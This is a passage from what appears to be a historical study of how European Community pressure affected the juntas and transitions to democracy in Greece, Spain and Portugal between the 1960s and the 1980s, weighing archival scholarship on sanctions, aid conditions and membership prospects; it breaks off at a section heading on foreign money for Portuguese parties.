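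Several European governments undercut the freeze as well. France sold Greece four missile-armed patrol boats and in June 1969 received Colonel Makarezos, a coup leader, at the Paris air show. West Germany was Greece's second-largest arms supplier, although its parliament resolved in April 1968 to end government credits to the country. Britain, which joined the Community in 1973, had decided early on to work with the regime. According to Declassified UK, British officials were interested in a large railcar order, towards which Britain might have contributed £1 million in aid. Yet Pipinelis regarded Britain as the main organiser of the campaign to expel Greece from the Council of Europe.

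The Americans and the larger European states supplied what an army in power needed most. The Community's freeze hurt farmers, borrowers and would-be migrant workers, but barely affected the pivotal officers.

### The failed opening of 1973

The Community kept to its position for seven years, despite pressure from both sides. In 1970 Socialists in the European Parliament proposed suspending or renouncing the agreement, but they withdrew the motion the next year. In 1972 Hans Edgar Jahn, a German Christian Democrat, drafted a report in favour of reorganising relations with Athens, but it drew so many objections that the Parliament never voted on it. The Community also refused a Greek request for the trade preferences it gave to developing countries.

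The regime hoped to benefit from the Community's coming enlargement. The agreement required a protocol to extend it to Britain, Denmark and Ireland, and Greek negotiators thought the talks might improve relations. But in the spring of 1973 the Commission told the Parliament that the enlarged Community would maintain the freeze.

*Europeanisation under authoritarian rule* (Tsakas 2020) studies the Federation of Greek Industries, the main employers' body. Its members' businesses were becoming more closely tied to western Europe, and they wanted Greece to join the Community. The federation therefore favoured political liberalisation to improve relations with the Community. But it had no democratic programme. It wanted a viable regime that could secure membership, and in 1973 it supported a controlled move to elections under authoritarian rule.

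In 1973 Papadopoulos began moving towards elections. Students had started protesting at the end of 1972 and occupied the Athens law faculty in March. On 1 June Papadopoulos declared a republic, and in July he held a plebiscite on a new constitution that made him president. In the autumn he appointed a civilian politician, Spyros Markezinis, as prime minister to prepare elections. According to an unsigned history on doc.surf, he hoped both to legitimise his rule and to repair his standing in Europe. This is plausible, but the history cites no document from Papadopoulos to support it.

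Papadopoulos's liberalisation lasted only weeks. In November students occupied the Athens Polytechnic, and the army crushed the protest. On 25 November Ioannidis, the head of the military police, overthrew Papadopoulos, and the planned elections never took place. Papadopoulos had opened the system enough to let opponents organise and to alarm the hard-liners, but had won over neither group.

Verney and Tsakaloyannis (1986), in *Linkage Politics*, examined the Community's role in the events of 1973. They objected that historians had explained the year through domestic politics or Cyprus, and had considered no outside influence except that of the United States. Markezinis blamed his fall on the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was openly displeased that the junta would not help move military supplies to Israel. But Markezinis's explanation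 is convenient for a prime minister who had lost control of events at home, and it should not settle the matter.

Tsakas's evidence makes the stronger case for European influence, though the influence was indirect. Exclusion from the Community gave businessmen a reason to want a more presentable government, but it did not make them want the army out of politics. If Papadopoulos had succeeded, the Community would have had to decide whether an election under his supervision was democratic enough, and it had no written definition of democracy to apply.

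### Collapse over Cyprus

On 4 April 1974 the European Parliament debated Greece again but found no majority for ending the agreement. Claude Cheysson, speaking for the Commission, said a democratic Greece could expect rapid and, he hoped, very generous economic help, and the chance to apply for membership. Ioannidis was in power at the time, and nothing suggests that this clear promise influenced him.

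That summer Archbishop Makarios, the president of Cyprus, demanded that Ioannidis remove the Greek officers stationed on the island. Ioannidis responded with a coup against Makarios. Turkey invaded on 20 July, the general staff deserted Ioannidis, and by 24 July Karamanlis had returned from exile in Paris to form a civilian government. Chalkos (2024), in *The international dimensions of the Metapolitefsi, 1974–1976*, attributes the regime's collapse to its intervention in Cyprus, as do most historians.

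The Community's pressure easily passes the first of the four tests, since it reached the regime years before the decision to leave. The result of the second test, whether the pressure changed the regime's choice, varies by decision. European pressure produced the timetable of 1969 and may have contributed to the opening of 1973. The officers handed over power in July 1974 in response to military failure. The freeze had hardly changed since 1967, so it cannot explain why they gave up in that particular week.

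Community pressure could still have weakened the regime gradually. Coufoudakis argues that pressure from the Community and other organisations reinforced the Greek public's passive resistance, and De Angelis and Karamouzi find that the loss of legitimacy troubled the dictators. But it was the commanders who abandoned Ioannidis, and no participant or document in these studies connects their decision with the Community, so the link required by the third test is missing.

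The fourth question is whether the regime would have fallen without the sanctions. It probably would have. Cyprus was a foreign crisis, but it was not a reward or threat designed to restore democracy, and the generals would have faced the same war even if the European Investment Bank had lent Greece the full amount. The economy was also in trouble. Tsakas gives inflation of 26.9% for 1974 and a 6.4% fall in output, though those figures include the months after the handover. De Angelis and Karamouzi call the effect of the freeze an open question, while noting that most studies have found little effect. Haritos concluded that, on the whole, the Community had not hastened the return of democracy.

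European archives are unlikely to establish what the Colonels thought. The Historical Archives of the European Union hold many files on Greece's early relations with the Community, according to HAEU's *Research Guides 1981 Enlargement*. Such files can show who proposed the freeze, which governments resisted it and how Greek diplomats replied. But an ambassador pleading for French support had good reason to exaggerate his government's good intentions, and Pipinelis, a civilian, did not necessarily speak for the officers. Haritos gathered testimony that the leaders in Athens followed the Community's statements closely, but he acknowledged that much of the Greek evidence was still inaccessible. Proof that the freeze affected a decision to stay or leave would have to come from the officers' own papers or from people who were present at their discussions.

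### From application to membership

The freeze had a clearer effect after the dictatorship ended. Many Greeks believed that the United States had tolerated the Colonels and then abandoned Greece over Cyprus, whereas the Community had at least refused to treat the regime as normal. Haritos considers the resulting goodwill toward the Community decisive in the timing of the Greek application. Karamanlis applied on 12 June 1975, less than a year after taking office. He used the ordinary membership article of the Rome treaty because the route through the association agreement might have taken until 1984.

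Karamanlis wanted Community membership to anchor the new democracy, protect Greece from Turkey and reduce its dependence on the United States. In September 1976 he told his cabinet that Greece would become a province of a united Europe and that "no one will be able to think of attacking it".

Greece applied while the Community was in recession and Britain was renegotiating its own terms, and accepting Greece would make it hard to refuse Spain and Portugal. The Commission's favourable opinion of 28 January 1976 therefore made entry conditional on a ten-year preparatory period. Karamouzi (2017), in *The only game in town?*, describes from archival sources how the Greek government reacted angrily and lobbied all nine member states. Two weeks later the Council unanimously rejected the Commission's opinion, which it had never done before with an applicant.

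The ministers did not dispute that Greece was economically weak, but they feared what might happen if they turned Karamanlis away. He had already taken Greece out of NATO's military command, and a growing socialist party under Andreas Papandreou opposed both NATO and the Community. A failure in Athens might also have unsettled Portugal, Spain and Italy. Karamanlis's fragility strengthened his bargaining position, as Schelling's point about weakness would suggest.

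France, which had shielded the Colonels in 1969, became Karamanlis's most useful ally. Confrontations Europe's *Platon, Giscard et l'adhésion de la Grèce à la Communauté européenne* (2017) credits his friend President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing with reviving stalled negotiations and overcoming other members' reservations. Greece signed the accession treaty on 28 May 1979 and joined on 1 January 1981.

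Membership gave Greek politicians and businesses a large stake in keeping the country democratic. But Haritos, writing as the negotiations neared their end, doubted that membership would fully protect Greece against another attempt to overthrow its government. He feared that the member states might again decide that events in Athens were an internal affair.

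## Spain: exclusion from the Community and the end of Franco's regime

Franco's government asked the Community for an association in 1962, got a trade agreement in 1970 and was still hoping for a better arrangement when Franco died. If the Community influenced Spain's rulers at all, it did so by withholding that better arrangement, whereas in Greece it froze an agreement that already existed.

The United States was also a patron of Franco's regime. Under agreements signed in September 1953, it used four air and naval bases in Spain and paid for them with military and economic aid. The regime did not depend on western Europe for its security, and at first it did not think it depended on western Europe for income either.

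### The application of 1962

When the Community's founders signed the Rome treaty in 1957, they bought 30% of Spain's exports and supplied 23% of its imports. Yet the regime thought it could stay aloof, according to Powell (2015) in *The Long Road to Europe*. Britain bought another 16% of Spanish exports, and Madrid hoped to trade through the looser British-led free trade association, which had readily admitted Portugal's dictatorship. That hope ended in August 1961, when Britain applied to join the Community. The Community's emerging farm policy also threatened Spanish fruit and vegetables. Franco and his closest aide, Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, feared that dealing with Brussels would expose them to political pressure, so the government's economic reformers had considerable difficulty persuading them to apply.

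On 9 February 1962 the foreign minister, Fernando Castiella, asked for an association that might lead "in time to a complete integration". The European Parliament had debated Birkelbach's report two weeks earlier. Spanish officials knew about it but went ahead because the Parliament had no power over admissions and the French and West German governments were friendly.

Fernández Soriano (2020), in *¿Asociación y democracia?*, traces Spain's 1962 request through the Community's archives. On 15 February, the French and West German representatives in Brussels wanted to give a positive answer, while those of the other four governments did not refuse but preferred to tell Madrid nothing for the moment. In the Commission, only the French Socialist Robert Marjolin opposed the request outright. In March the Council agreed on a reply "as neutral as possible", which was an acknowledgement of receipt.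 The Community therefore did not quite turn Spain down in 1962.

Opposition hardened in June, when more than a hundred Spanish opponents of Franco met at a congress in Munich and declared that any association with Europe required democratic institutions. The regime made those who lived in Spain choose between exile and confinement. The lower house of the Dutch parliament then instructed its government, against the foreign minister's advice, to insist that applicants respect the European Convention on Human Rights. In October the Commission put all applications on hold until the talks with Britain had finished, and the Spanish government could blame the delay on this general hold.

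Many Spaniards learned from the episode that the Community had a political objection to their government, but Franco learned much less about what he would gain by meeting it. He had supporters in Paris and Bonn and opponents in The Hague and Brussels, and the Community had not made a decision.

### The agreement of 1970

Castiella wrote again in February 1964. Paul-Henri Spaak, Belgium's Socialist foreign minister, chaired the Council that spring. His own party opposed any talks with Spain. Spaak told the Belgian Senate that an association was impossible because a country like Spain could not take part in the European Parliament. He then asked his fellow Socialists why Belgium, which already traded with Spain and kept an embassy there, should refuse to negotiate at all. The Council adopted his compromise in June and offered talks without stating their purpose. Italy's representative later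 suggested working out the content of an agreement before deciding what to call it. The name eventually chosen was "preferential agreement", a new term that officials proposed in 1967 in place of "association".

Spain and the Community signed a trade agreement on 29 June 1970. The Community cut its tariffs on industrial goods by 63% on average, and Spain cut its own by 25%. A second stage, leading towards a customs union, required new negotiations. *The European Economic Community and the End of the Franco Regime* (Moreno Juste, 2015) reports that the Community took care not to complete this stage until Franco was dead and his regime was over.

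By then the Community mattered a great deal to Spain. According to Powell, it bought 46% of Spanish exports in 1970, 48% in 1977 and 52% in 1985. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the Community grew from six members to ten, but all are far above the 30% of 1957. In 1977 the Community also bought 57% of Spain's agricultural exports, and some 900,000 Spaniards worked in its member countries.

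This dependence gave the Community potential leverage, but the 1970 agreement partly reduced it. The prospect of membership rewards a ruler for democratizing only to the extent that membership offers more than he can get without it. The agreement gave Spain's exporters easier access to the common market while Franco was still in power, though Spain still lacked a place in the farm policy, a vote in the Council and recognition as a normal European country. The advantage of membership grew again in 1973, when Britain joined and raised tariffs on Spanish produce that it had previously let in freely.

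Some governments also made the condition for membership less clear. The French president, Georges Pompidou, told a press conference in September 1972 that he wanted Spain in the common market as soon as possible, although he acknowledged that others had political objections. The same year, the West German foreign minister, Walter Scheel, said in Madrid that Spain's political structures had to come into harmony with those of the Community, but added that "harmony does not mean identity." In 1973 the Spanish writer José Luis López Aranguren, whom Balios and Muñoz Sánchez quote, asked whether democratic concessions were worth the risk if the Community was eventually going to let Spain in anyway.

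### The executions of September 1975

In December 1970 a military court in Burgos sentenced members of ETA, the armed Basque separatist group, to death. Crowds protested across Europe, the Commission warned Madrid about the consequences, and Franco commuted the sentences. This is the closest outside pressure came to changing Franco's mind. But the regime also responded by organising large demonstrations of support for him, which strengthened the hard-liners who opposed any reform.

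Five years later Franco did not relent. In August 1975 the government brought back summary military trials for terrorism, with the death penalty, and applied the new law to earlier killings. Eleven members of ETA and of FRAP, a small far-left group, stood trial. The European Parliament demanded that the Community suspend all relations with Spain if the executions went ahead. On 26 September the Spanish cabinet, chaired by a very frail Franco, confirmed five of the death sentences. Firing squads shot the five men the next morning.

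The warning arrived in time but failed, perhaps partly because the Community had little intention of doing serious damage. The Commission considered revoking the 1970 agreement but decided against it because some member states would have lost trade. It chose instead to suspend talks on a new agreement, and Moreno Juste records that it counted the limited harm to Spain among the advantages of doing so. The foreign ministers confirmed the suspension on 6 October. Denmark and the Netherlands had wanted to revoke the agreement, whereas France feared that direct criticism would encourage violence and reduce its influence after Franco's death. All the members except Ireland recalled their ambassadors, but they failed to do so jointly, and the West German ambassador returned within days.

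The United States announced on 4 October that it intended to renew its agreements with Spain. In Madrid, nearly a million people had gathered on 1 October to support Franco against foreign provocation. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez think the reaction abroad made the government feel stronger at home, although it destroyed what respectability the regime had built over decades. The talks resumed in January 1976.

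The pressure did produce one small concession, a passport for Felipe González, the young leader of the banned Socialist party (PSOE), who wanted to attend a congress of West Germany's Social Democrats (SPD). Moreno Juste lists the passport among the gestures that the prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, made after receiving stern letters from the British, French and West German leaders. Muñoz Sánchez, in *A European Answer to the Spanish Question*, gives a more exact account based on the West German ambassador's reports. After Arias refused the passport, the ambassador, Georg von Lilienfeld, repeatedly pressed Prince Juan Carlos, who eventually got Arias to grant it. The request succeeded because Franco was dying and Juan Carlos would soon need European approval.

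### From Arias Navarro to Suárez

Franco died on 20 November 1975. In his first speech as king, Juan Carlos said that Spaniards were Europeans and that Europe had to take Spain into account. But he kept Arias, who wanted a Spanish-style democracy that would preserve much of the old system. Arias planned a parliament with an elected lower house and a corporatist senate, which would represent official bodies and interests instead of voters. Under his plan, the Communists would stay illegal.

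The Community was generous at first, agreeing to resume talks before the new government had done much to deserve it, largely to strengthen the king at home. The Spanish government asked the Nine directly what minimum of freedom the country would need before it could apply to join. This is good evidence that the government was taking the membership condition into account in its planning. It also suggests that Arias's ministers wanted to concede as little as possible.

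Events in Spain soon made Arias's programme look inadequate. Strikes spread, and in March 1976 police killed five workers in the Basque city of Vitoria. In April the authorities arrested opposition leaders who had met to announce a united platform, and the Community's heads of government protested formally. The foreign minister, José María de Areilza, toured the nine capitals but failed to convince his hosts that the government could deliver reform. No head of government from the Nine visited Madrid or invited Arias or the king. Socialists governed in six of the nine countries, and their leaders now criticised Arias in public.

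In May, Maurice Faure, a French member of the European Parliament who reported to it on Spain, gave the clearest statement of what the Community wanted. He wrote that a half-corporatist parliament "would not measure up to the democratic standards" of western Europe. He also objected to holding elections without the Communists, since legal Communist parties were common in Western democracies. The Parliament adopted his text, becoming the first Community institution to name requirements for Spain, two in this case, that anybody could check. Kissinger had given Arias the opposite advice on a visit to Madrid, telling him to move slowly and keep the Communists illegal.

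In July 1976 the king replaced Arias with Adolfo Suárez. Powell attributes the dismissal mainly to Arias's failure to lead at home, with European pressure as a significant secondary cause. That seems about right, since the strikes and police violence had discredited Arias independently of European pressure, and the opposition was uniting against him. The king also risked losing his throne if he stayed tied to Arias. He owed his position to a dictator, and Greek voters had abolished their monarchy in December 1974.

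European coldness mattered because the king lacked recognition. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez argue that he could not have endured it for long, and that he tried to escape it by arranging an official visit to the United States. In June 1976 he told Congress that he was determined to establish democracy, and he came home strong enough to remove Arias. An alternative patron usually helps a ruler resist outside demands, but the king used American approval to do what the Europeans were asking for. The visit probably affected the timing of his actions more than their aim, and *International dimensions of democratisation* rates the overall influence of the United States and NATO on the transition as relatively limited.

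According to Muñoz Sánchez, the West German government knew by 1972 at the latest that Juan Carlos meant to bring in democracy once he was king. If so, the Europeans did not give him that aim, but the cold treatment of 1976 gave him a reason to hurry and an argument to use against Arias. The external incentives model allows for a similar case, in which a reforming leader uses outside conditions to overcome resistance at home.

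### The Communists and the first election

The king instructed Suárez to legalise all the parties and hold free elections within a year. Including the Communists was a change from August 1975, when Juan Carlos had told Lilienfeld that as king he would work with all the major illegal parties except them.

Faure's demand came between those two dates, so it may have changed the king's mind. But the winter's strikes may have done so, or the realisation that an election without the best-organised opposition party would convince nobody. A letter or minute in which the king or Suárez gave Europe as the reason would settle the matter.

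Many of the European politicians who pressed Suárez on this point disliked the Communists. West Germany's Social Democrats had begun backing the PSOE in the spring of 1975 because the revolution in Portugal made them fear a Communist advance in Spain. They offered González money and organisational help so that his party could win more votes than the Communists. Suárez also had orders to help the PSOE. His government put González on television and allowed the party to hold its congress in Madrid, with Europe's leading Socialists as guests, while the Communist leader, Santiago Carrillo, was still hiding in the city. Legalising the Communists was less risky once they had a strong rival on the left.

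Suárez met Faure's conditions one at a time. Faure went to Madrid, spoke to the government and the opposition, and gave the new prime minister the benefit of the doubt. In December 1976 voters approved the Law for Political Reform, which replaced the planned corporatist chamber with a mostly elected Senate, and Faure returned to express the European Parliament's satisfaction. Suárez legalised the Communist Party in April 1977, and the Parliament passed a resolution praising him. The navy minister, Admiral Gabriel Pita da Veiga, resigned in protest at the legalisation, which showed that the prospect of joining the Community had not persuaded every senior officer to accept its conditions.

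In the June election, the PSOE won almost 30% of the vote, five points behind Suárez's party, and used its strength in parliament to force a new constitution, which Suárez had not planned. In July the European Parliament said it wanted Spain in the Community as soon as possible, and Suárez applied to join on 28 July 1977.

The legalisation of the Communists is the decision between Franco's death and the election that European pressure most plausibly influenced. The European demand was specific and public, and it came before the decision. The king had earlier opposed legalisation, and the United States was advising against it. European pressure had less influence on the decision to hold free elections at all, because the king already wanted them and the strikers and the opposition had made Arias's alternative unworkable.

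### Did exclusion weaken the regime?

Historians disagree more sharply about the years before 1975. Powell considers the Community's strategy towards Franco a success. He argues that the veto on membership helped undermine the coalition behind the regime, because some of the regime's supporters came to see the dictatorship as an obstacle to their future prosperity, and that it also led Spaniards to equate Europe with democracy. An association with the Community would have let Franco claim that the democracies had accepted him.

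Powell, following Laurence Whitehead, also argues that the prospect of Community membership reassured Spaniards with property, many of whom feared that the end of the dictatorship would bring revolution. Membership promised free movement of capital, the right to work abroad and legal protection against arbitrary confiscation. People who expected these guarantees had less reason to defend the regime. In terms of the earlier numerical example, the prospect of membership raised the value of a negotiated exit for the regime's supporters, even though it offered Franco himself nothing. Whitehead also suggests, though this cannot be tested, that similar guarantees in the 1930s would have made such people much less willing to take up arms against the Spanish Republic.

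Muñoz Sánchez, drawing mostly on West German archives, denies that the Community put any pressure on Franco's regime to democratise. When the SPD entered government in December 1966, its leader, Willy Brandt, sent an official to Madrid to promise continued support for Spain's interests in Brussels. After the Burgos trial, the West German government assured the regime that the Council would not attach political conditions to the trade agreement. In February 1974, when the young anarchist Salvador Puig Antich was facing execution, West Germany, which held the Council's presidency, proposed that the Council should not ask for mercy. The SPD's leaders sincerely believed that trade and contact would soften the dictatorship. Torres i Mañá (2025), in *Towards a "Europe of Democracy"*, describes the same policy of "change through rapprochement" in France. González told the SPD's congress in November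 1975 that accepting the regime in this way had the opposite effect.

Guirao (2021) takes the criticism furthest in *The European rescue of the Franco regime, 1950-1975*. Guirao argues that European integration never threatened the regime, and that without steady material help from western Europe Franco would have found it much harder to achieve the stability that kept him in power until he died. Fernández Soriano is more moderate. He finds that the democratic condition emerged in the 1960s as a compromise between political actors, such as parties and trade unions, that wanted no dealings with a dictatorship and others that did not object to having one as a member. The condition became an unwritten rule partly because Spain's application forced these actors to argue about it.

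The two camps agree on most of the facts, including that the Community traded with Franco's Spain but did not admit it. They disagree about how this affected the regime, and for the period up to 1975 the critics have the stronger case. Spain's economy grew faster between 1959 and 1974 than that of any other OECD country except Japan. Powell himself credits the 1970 agreement with contributing to this growth, so it is hard to argue that exclusion hurt the regime's supporters much. Spanish industrialists were also ambivalent about membership when it became a real prospect. Their main association supported it in general but feared more efficient competitors and asked for a ten-year transition. If the veto had seriously weakened the ruling coalition, one would expect some sign of it in September 1975, but the cabinet approved the executions that month.

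Powell's case is stronger for the period after Franco's death, and some of the evidence comes from his main critic, Muñoz Sánchez, who writes that Spain's undemocratic leaders knew the monarchy would quickly lose its legitimacy after Franco if they could not take the country into the Community. They could have learned this only because the Community had kept Spain out. France and West Germany would have granted Spain an association in 1962 or 1964, but the other four governments resisted, so the reward was still there for Franco's successors to earn.

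The reassurance argument is plausible but hard to verify. All the main Spanish parties, including the Communists, supported membership, and 58% of Spaniards viewed it favourably in April 1980, with only 5% against. Such broad support would be expected if membership calmed the fears of the right, but also if Spaniards simply wanted to be richer and less isolated. To show that reassurance changed the outcome, historians would need evidence of landowners, bankers or officials who dropped their resistance to democracy because they expected the Community to protect them.

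### The coup attempt of February 1981

The army had the means to reverse Spain's transition to democracy, and the prospect of Community membership did not deter some officers from trying. Formal negotiations opened in February 1979. On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and a force of civil guards seized the lower house of parliament during a vote to install a new prime minister, and General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The king ordered the regional commanders to stay loyal and appeared on television in uniform after one in the morning. The coup collapsed on 24 February.

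The plotters were not deterred. There is little direct evidence of what, if anything, they thought about Europe. Milans justified taking control of Valencia by citing a power vacuum in Madrid, and his proclamation did not mention the Community.

The king's broadcast did not mention Community membership either. He said that the Crown would not tolerate an attempt to interrupt by force the democratic process laid down in the constitution. He certainly cared about membership, which he had made a national goal in his first speech as king, and he could guess from the Community's freeze of its association with Greece what a military government would do to Spain's application. But he had sufficient reason to resist the coup even without the prospect of membership. His brother-in-law, King Constantine of Greece, had sworn in the Colonels' government in 1967 and ended up in exile without a throne.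 If Juan Carlos had accepted the coup, he would also have had no claim on the loyalty of the parties that had accepted him.

The Community had little hold over the commanders who stayed in barracks. It bought no weapons, trained no officers and had no military role. Spain was not yet in NATO, and its forces' main foreign connection was with the Americans. If Europe influenced these pivotal officers, it probably did so through the king, whose orders they were waiting for.

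The coup is also a poor test of what a firm offer of membership might have done, because Spain did not have one. In June 1980 President Giscard d'Estaing announced that Spain and Portugal would have to wait until the Community had dealt with the consequences of British membership. An officer considering a coup in early 1981 could reasonably have thought that Spain had little to lose in its relations with the Community.

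The Commission condemned the coup and the European Parliament called for faster negotiations, but the member governments did not hurry. Giscard's successor, François Mitterrand, maintained the French objections to the cost of the farm policy and competition from Spanish growers. The new Spanish prime minister, Leopoldo Calvo Sotelo, took Spain into NATO in May 1982, partly to make the country more attractive to the allies who were also Community members. NATO membership gave Spanish officers a professional tie to western Europe that the Community could not offer.

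West Germany broke the deadlock at a summit in Stuttgart in June 1983, when Chancellor Helmut Kohl linked the settlement of the Community's budget crisis to the entry of Spain and Portugal. France could not have more money for the farm policy until it let them in. The governments settled the budget dispute a year later at Fontainebleau. Klaus Wettig, a German Socialist in the European Parliament, complained in 1985 that "five thousand tonnes of tomato puree" had seemed more important than the history. González, by now prime minister, also had some leverage because he had promised a referendum on leaving NATO. He did not hold it until March 1986, after Spain had joined the Community. Spain signed the accession treaty on 12 June 1985 and became a member on 1 January 1986, eight and a half years after Suárez applied.

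## Portugal: conditional aid and the officers in government

Portugal's dictatorship fell to a military coup, not to outside pressure. The Community had signed a trade agreement with Marcelo Caetano's government in 1972, and western governments expected the regime to last. On 24 April 1974 Mário Soares, the exiled leader of Portugal's small Socialist Party, told Social Democrats in Bonn that a military coup was imminent. According to Balios and Muñoz Sánchez, they listened with sympathy, but he had made such predictions before. The Armed Forces Movement overthrew Caetano the next day.

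Officers then governed Portugal themselves, so the case tests a different claim about outside influence, the claim that foreign money and the prospect of Community membership steered them towards elections and later out of politics. The officers made the commitment to hold elections themselves, in a programme their movement published on 26 April 1974. It promised a vote within a year for a Constituent Assembly to write a new constitution. Foreigners could still have influenced whether the officers kept this promise and let the winners govern.

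### The election of April 1975

Vasco Gonçalves, an officer sympathetic to the Communists, became prime minister in July 1974. In September the conservative president, General António de Spínola, resigned, and General Francisco Costa Gomes replaced him. On 11 March 1975 Spínola took part in a failed coup, which strengthened the radicals he wanted to remove. The movement's officers met that night. According to *A pacted transition?* (Castaño 2024), most of those present wanted to cancel the election or postpone it indefinitely, and only strong opposition from Costa Gomes stopped them. The officers created an all-military Council of the Revolution, and the government nationalised the banks and key industries. On 11 April the political parties, afraid that the election would not be held at all, signed a pact that gave the Council power over the future president and government.

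West Germany made its offer during the election campaign. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt feared that a Communist takeover in Lisbon would wreck détente, the easing of tension between the Western and Soviet blocs. Portugal's weak economy gave him an opening. *The 25 April as seen from abroad* (Castaño, Gavín and colleagues, 2024) includes a study of the West German press, which reported slower foreign investment, fewer tourists and rising inflation. Wages at German companies in Portugal had risen by 50% to 100% within months of the coup. The West German government announced 70 million marks in financial assistance. The public took this for a gesture of solidarity, but German officials told the Portuguese government that the money could not be used to build socialism, which ruled out spending it on the newly nationalised companies.

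On 25 April 1975 the Socialists won almost 38% of the vote and the Communists 12%. Together, the parties that wanted a pluralist democracy took 72%. Radical officers had urged people to cast blank ballots, but only 7% of ballots were blank or void. The German offer does not explain why the election took place, since Costa Gomes had already saved it in March. The government did not change immediately and Gonçalves stayed in office, but he now had rivals with a mandate from the voters.

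### The summer and autumn of 1975

The Community was slower to act than West Germany. Portuguese ministers asked it for economic help in June 1974, and it did nothing for the rest of that year. *Underwriting Democracy* (Cunha, 2015), which traces the aid through the Community's archives, reports that the Commission proposed emergency aid on 11 June 1975 to help Portugal towards a pluralist democracy. If Portugal abandoned that goal, the Commission wrote, "all the arguments in favour of that help will lose their legitimacy". Christopher Soames, the commissioner for external relations, wanted the aid to be immediate and substantial. Many European leaders doubted that it would do any good, and President Giscard d'Estaing of France opposed giving any to a country that might become communist.

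Balios and Muñoz Sánchez write that the Community approved a special fund within weeks of the German offer. Cunha's more exact dates show that the Community offered money over the summer but did not commit any.

Gonçalves resented the condition and complained to a delegation from the European Parliament that western Europe wanted the Portuguese authorities to behave like "good kids". He had some reason to be annoyed, because Caetano's government had never faced such terms.

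The conflict in Lisbon reached a crisis in July, when the movement's assembly approved a plan for popular committees that left out the elected Constituent Assembly entirely. The Socialists left the government on 10 July, the centre-right Popular Democrats soon followed, and both parties held large rallies against Gonçalves. The European Council, meeting in Brussels on 16 and 17 July, said the Community was ready to discuss closer economic and financial cooperation with Portugal, but "can give support only to a democracy of a pluralist nature".

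Some doubted that this would work. Segal, in *Unanswered questions at Wilson's summit*, a report for the *Spectator*, pointed out that the Community did not normally tie its economic relations to politics, and that its members traded extensively with communist states. He asked what the West could do if the Portuguese Communists seized power and applied to join Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. In the House of Commons on 6 August, an MP asked why aid to Portugal should depend on democracy when Britain aided undemocratic countries elsewhere. James Callaghan, then foreign secretary, replied that he knew of no dictatorship in Europe that received financial aid of this sort (Hansard, 1975). His answer was reasonable for loans, which the Community had withheld from the Greek Colonels, but it left out the trade agreements with Franco and Caetano.

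Between those two dates Costa Gomes went to Helsinki, where 35 governments were signing an agreement on European security. Schmidt, US President Gerald Ford and others warned him that a socialist Portugal would risk international isolation. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez write that he saw how serious the situation was and, once home, began dismantling Gonçalves's government in a controlled way. In August nine members of the Council of the Revolution published a protest against a "revolutionary vanguard" trying to impose its project on the country. The foreign minister, Major Ernesto Melo Antunes, was the leading figure among these moderate officers. By late September a new government had replaced Gonçalves's.

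The Community approved its emergency aid on 7 October. Hansard (1976) confirms the usual figure of 150 million units of account (the Community's accounting currency), which the foreign ministers asked the European Investment Bank to lend Portugal with a 3% interest rebate. Only the rebate was a gift, worth 4.5 million units a year on the full amount, and Britain put its share of the cost at about £2.3 million. At the end of March 1976 the bank and the Portuguese government were still discussing how to use the loans.

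The struggle among the officers continued after the aid was agreed. Radical forces dominated Lisbon and the south, while moderates and conservatives held the centre and north. The country came close to civil war. On 25 November moderate forces led by António Ramalho Eanes defeated the radicals. The Communist Party backed down in time to keep its place in the government.

### Whether the promise worked

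The order of events cannot show whether the Community's condition had any effect. The money would have followed Gonçalves's departure whether the promise of aid helped to remove him or he fell for purely Portuguese reasons and the Community then rewarded his successors. No one had spent any of the Community's loans by 25 November, so only the expectation of them could have influenced the officers.

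Some of the officers in government wanted the pressure that came with European aid, which is the best evidence that it influenced them. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez report that the Socialists encouraged the Europeans to combine offers with threats, and that Melo Antunes and the moderate officers did the same more discreetly. Melo Antunes had visited Bonn in May, so he knew firsthand what the West Germans were offering and on what terms. One faction of the military government thus appears to have used the conditions on European aid against another.

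The claim about Helsinki is weaker because it depends mostly on timing. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez quote nothing from Costa Gomes to show that the warnings changed his mind, and he had already stood up to the radicals in March, before West Germany had offered anything. Castaño attributes Gonçalves's fall to the parties' rallies and the revolt of the nine officers, and gives foreign aid no role. The Socialists had left the government six days before the European Council met.

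The first of the four tests gives a clear result, since the offer and the warnings reached the officers before they removed Gonçalves. Some evidence connects this foreign pressure to his removal, but there is little evidence that Costa Gomes would otherwise have kept him. The pressure probably hastened the prime minister's departure, but he was already losing the army's support and had never had the support of most voters.

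In 1975, the prospect of membership mattered less than the loans. Gonçalves's governments were more interested in ties with the Third World than in joining the Community. On his visit to Bonn, Melo Antunes said Portugal was excluded because its economy was poorly developed, and did not mention its politics.

### Kissinger and the Europeans

Kissinger thought that Portugal was lost and the Europeans were wasting their time. He believed western governments should speed up the Communist takeover by refusing aid and expelling the country from NATO. He expected the result to frighten voters elsewhere in southern Europe, especially in Italy, away from their own Communist parties. Historians call this his "vaccine theory". He dismissed the April election as a "popularity contest", and he wanted Franco's Spain to take Portugal's place in NATO.

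This plan was clearly flawed as an inducement because Kissinger proposed to punish Portugal for an outcome he already took for granted. Moderate officers would have gained nothing from the United States by removing Gonçalves, whereas the European offer, though small, gave them some incentive to do so.

The European governments told Washington that transatlantic relations would suffer if it persisted. Frank Carlucci, the new American ambassador in Lisbon, also came to disagree with Kissinger. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez write that his original task was to prepare for Portugal's separation from the West, but that he ended up recommending the European policy. Cunha also writes that Carlucci wanted to help the moderates, and that his approach prevailed. Kissinger gave way without changing his mind about Portugal's prospects. It is hard to say whether the allies or Carlucci influenced him more, since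 they wanted the same policy.

Kissinger's pessimism may have helped the Europeans. Costa Gomes would have found their warnings of isolation easier to believe if he knew that the American secretary of state was willing to cut Portugal off. However, there is no direct evidence that he reasoned this way.

The Soviet Union was the obvious alternative patron for a radical government in Lisbon. In the spring of 1975 western governments warned Moscow that events in Portugal could endanger the Helsinki summit, which the Soviet leaders wanted. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez think that Moscow then stopped helping the Portuguese Communists. There is reason to doubt this. On 6 August a questioner told Callaghan that Harold Wilson, the prime minister, had acknowledged the day before that Soviet Communist Party funds were going to the Portuguese party, and Callaghan did not deny it. But funding a party cost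 much less than supporting a country. The Soviet Union was unwilling to give up détente for a socialist government inside NATO, so Gonçalves had no other source for the credit that western Europe was withholding.

### Foreign money for Portuguese parties

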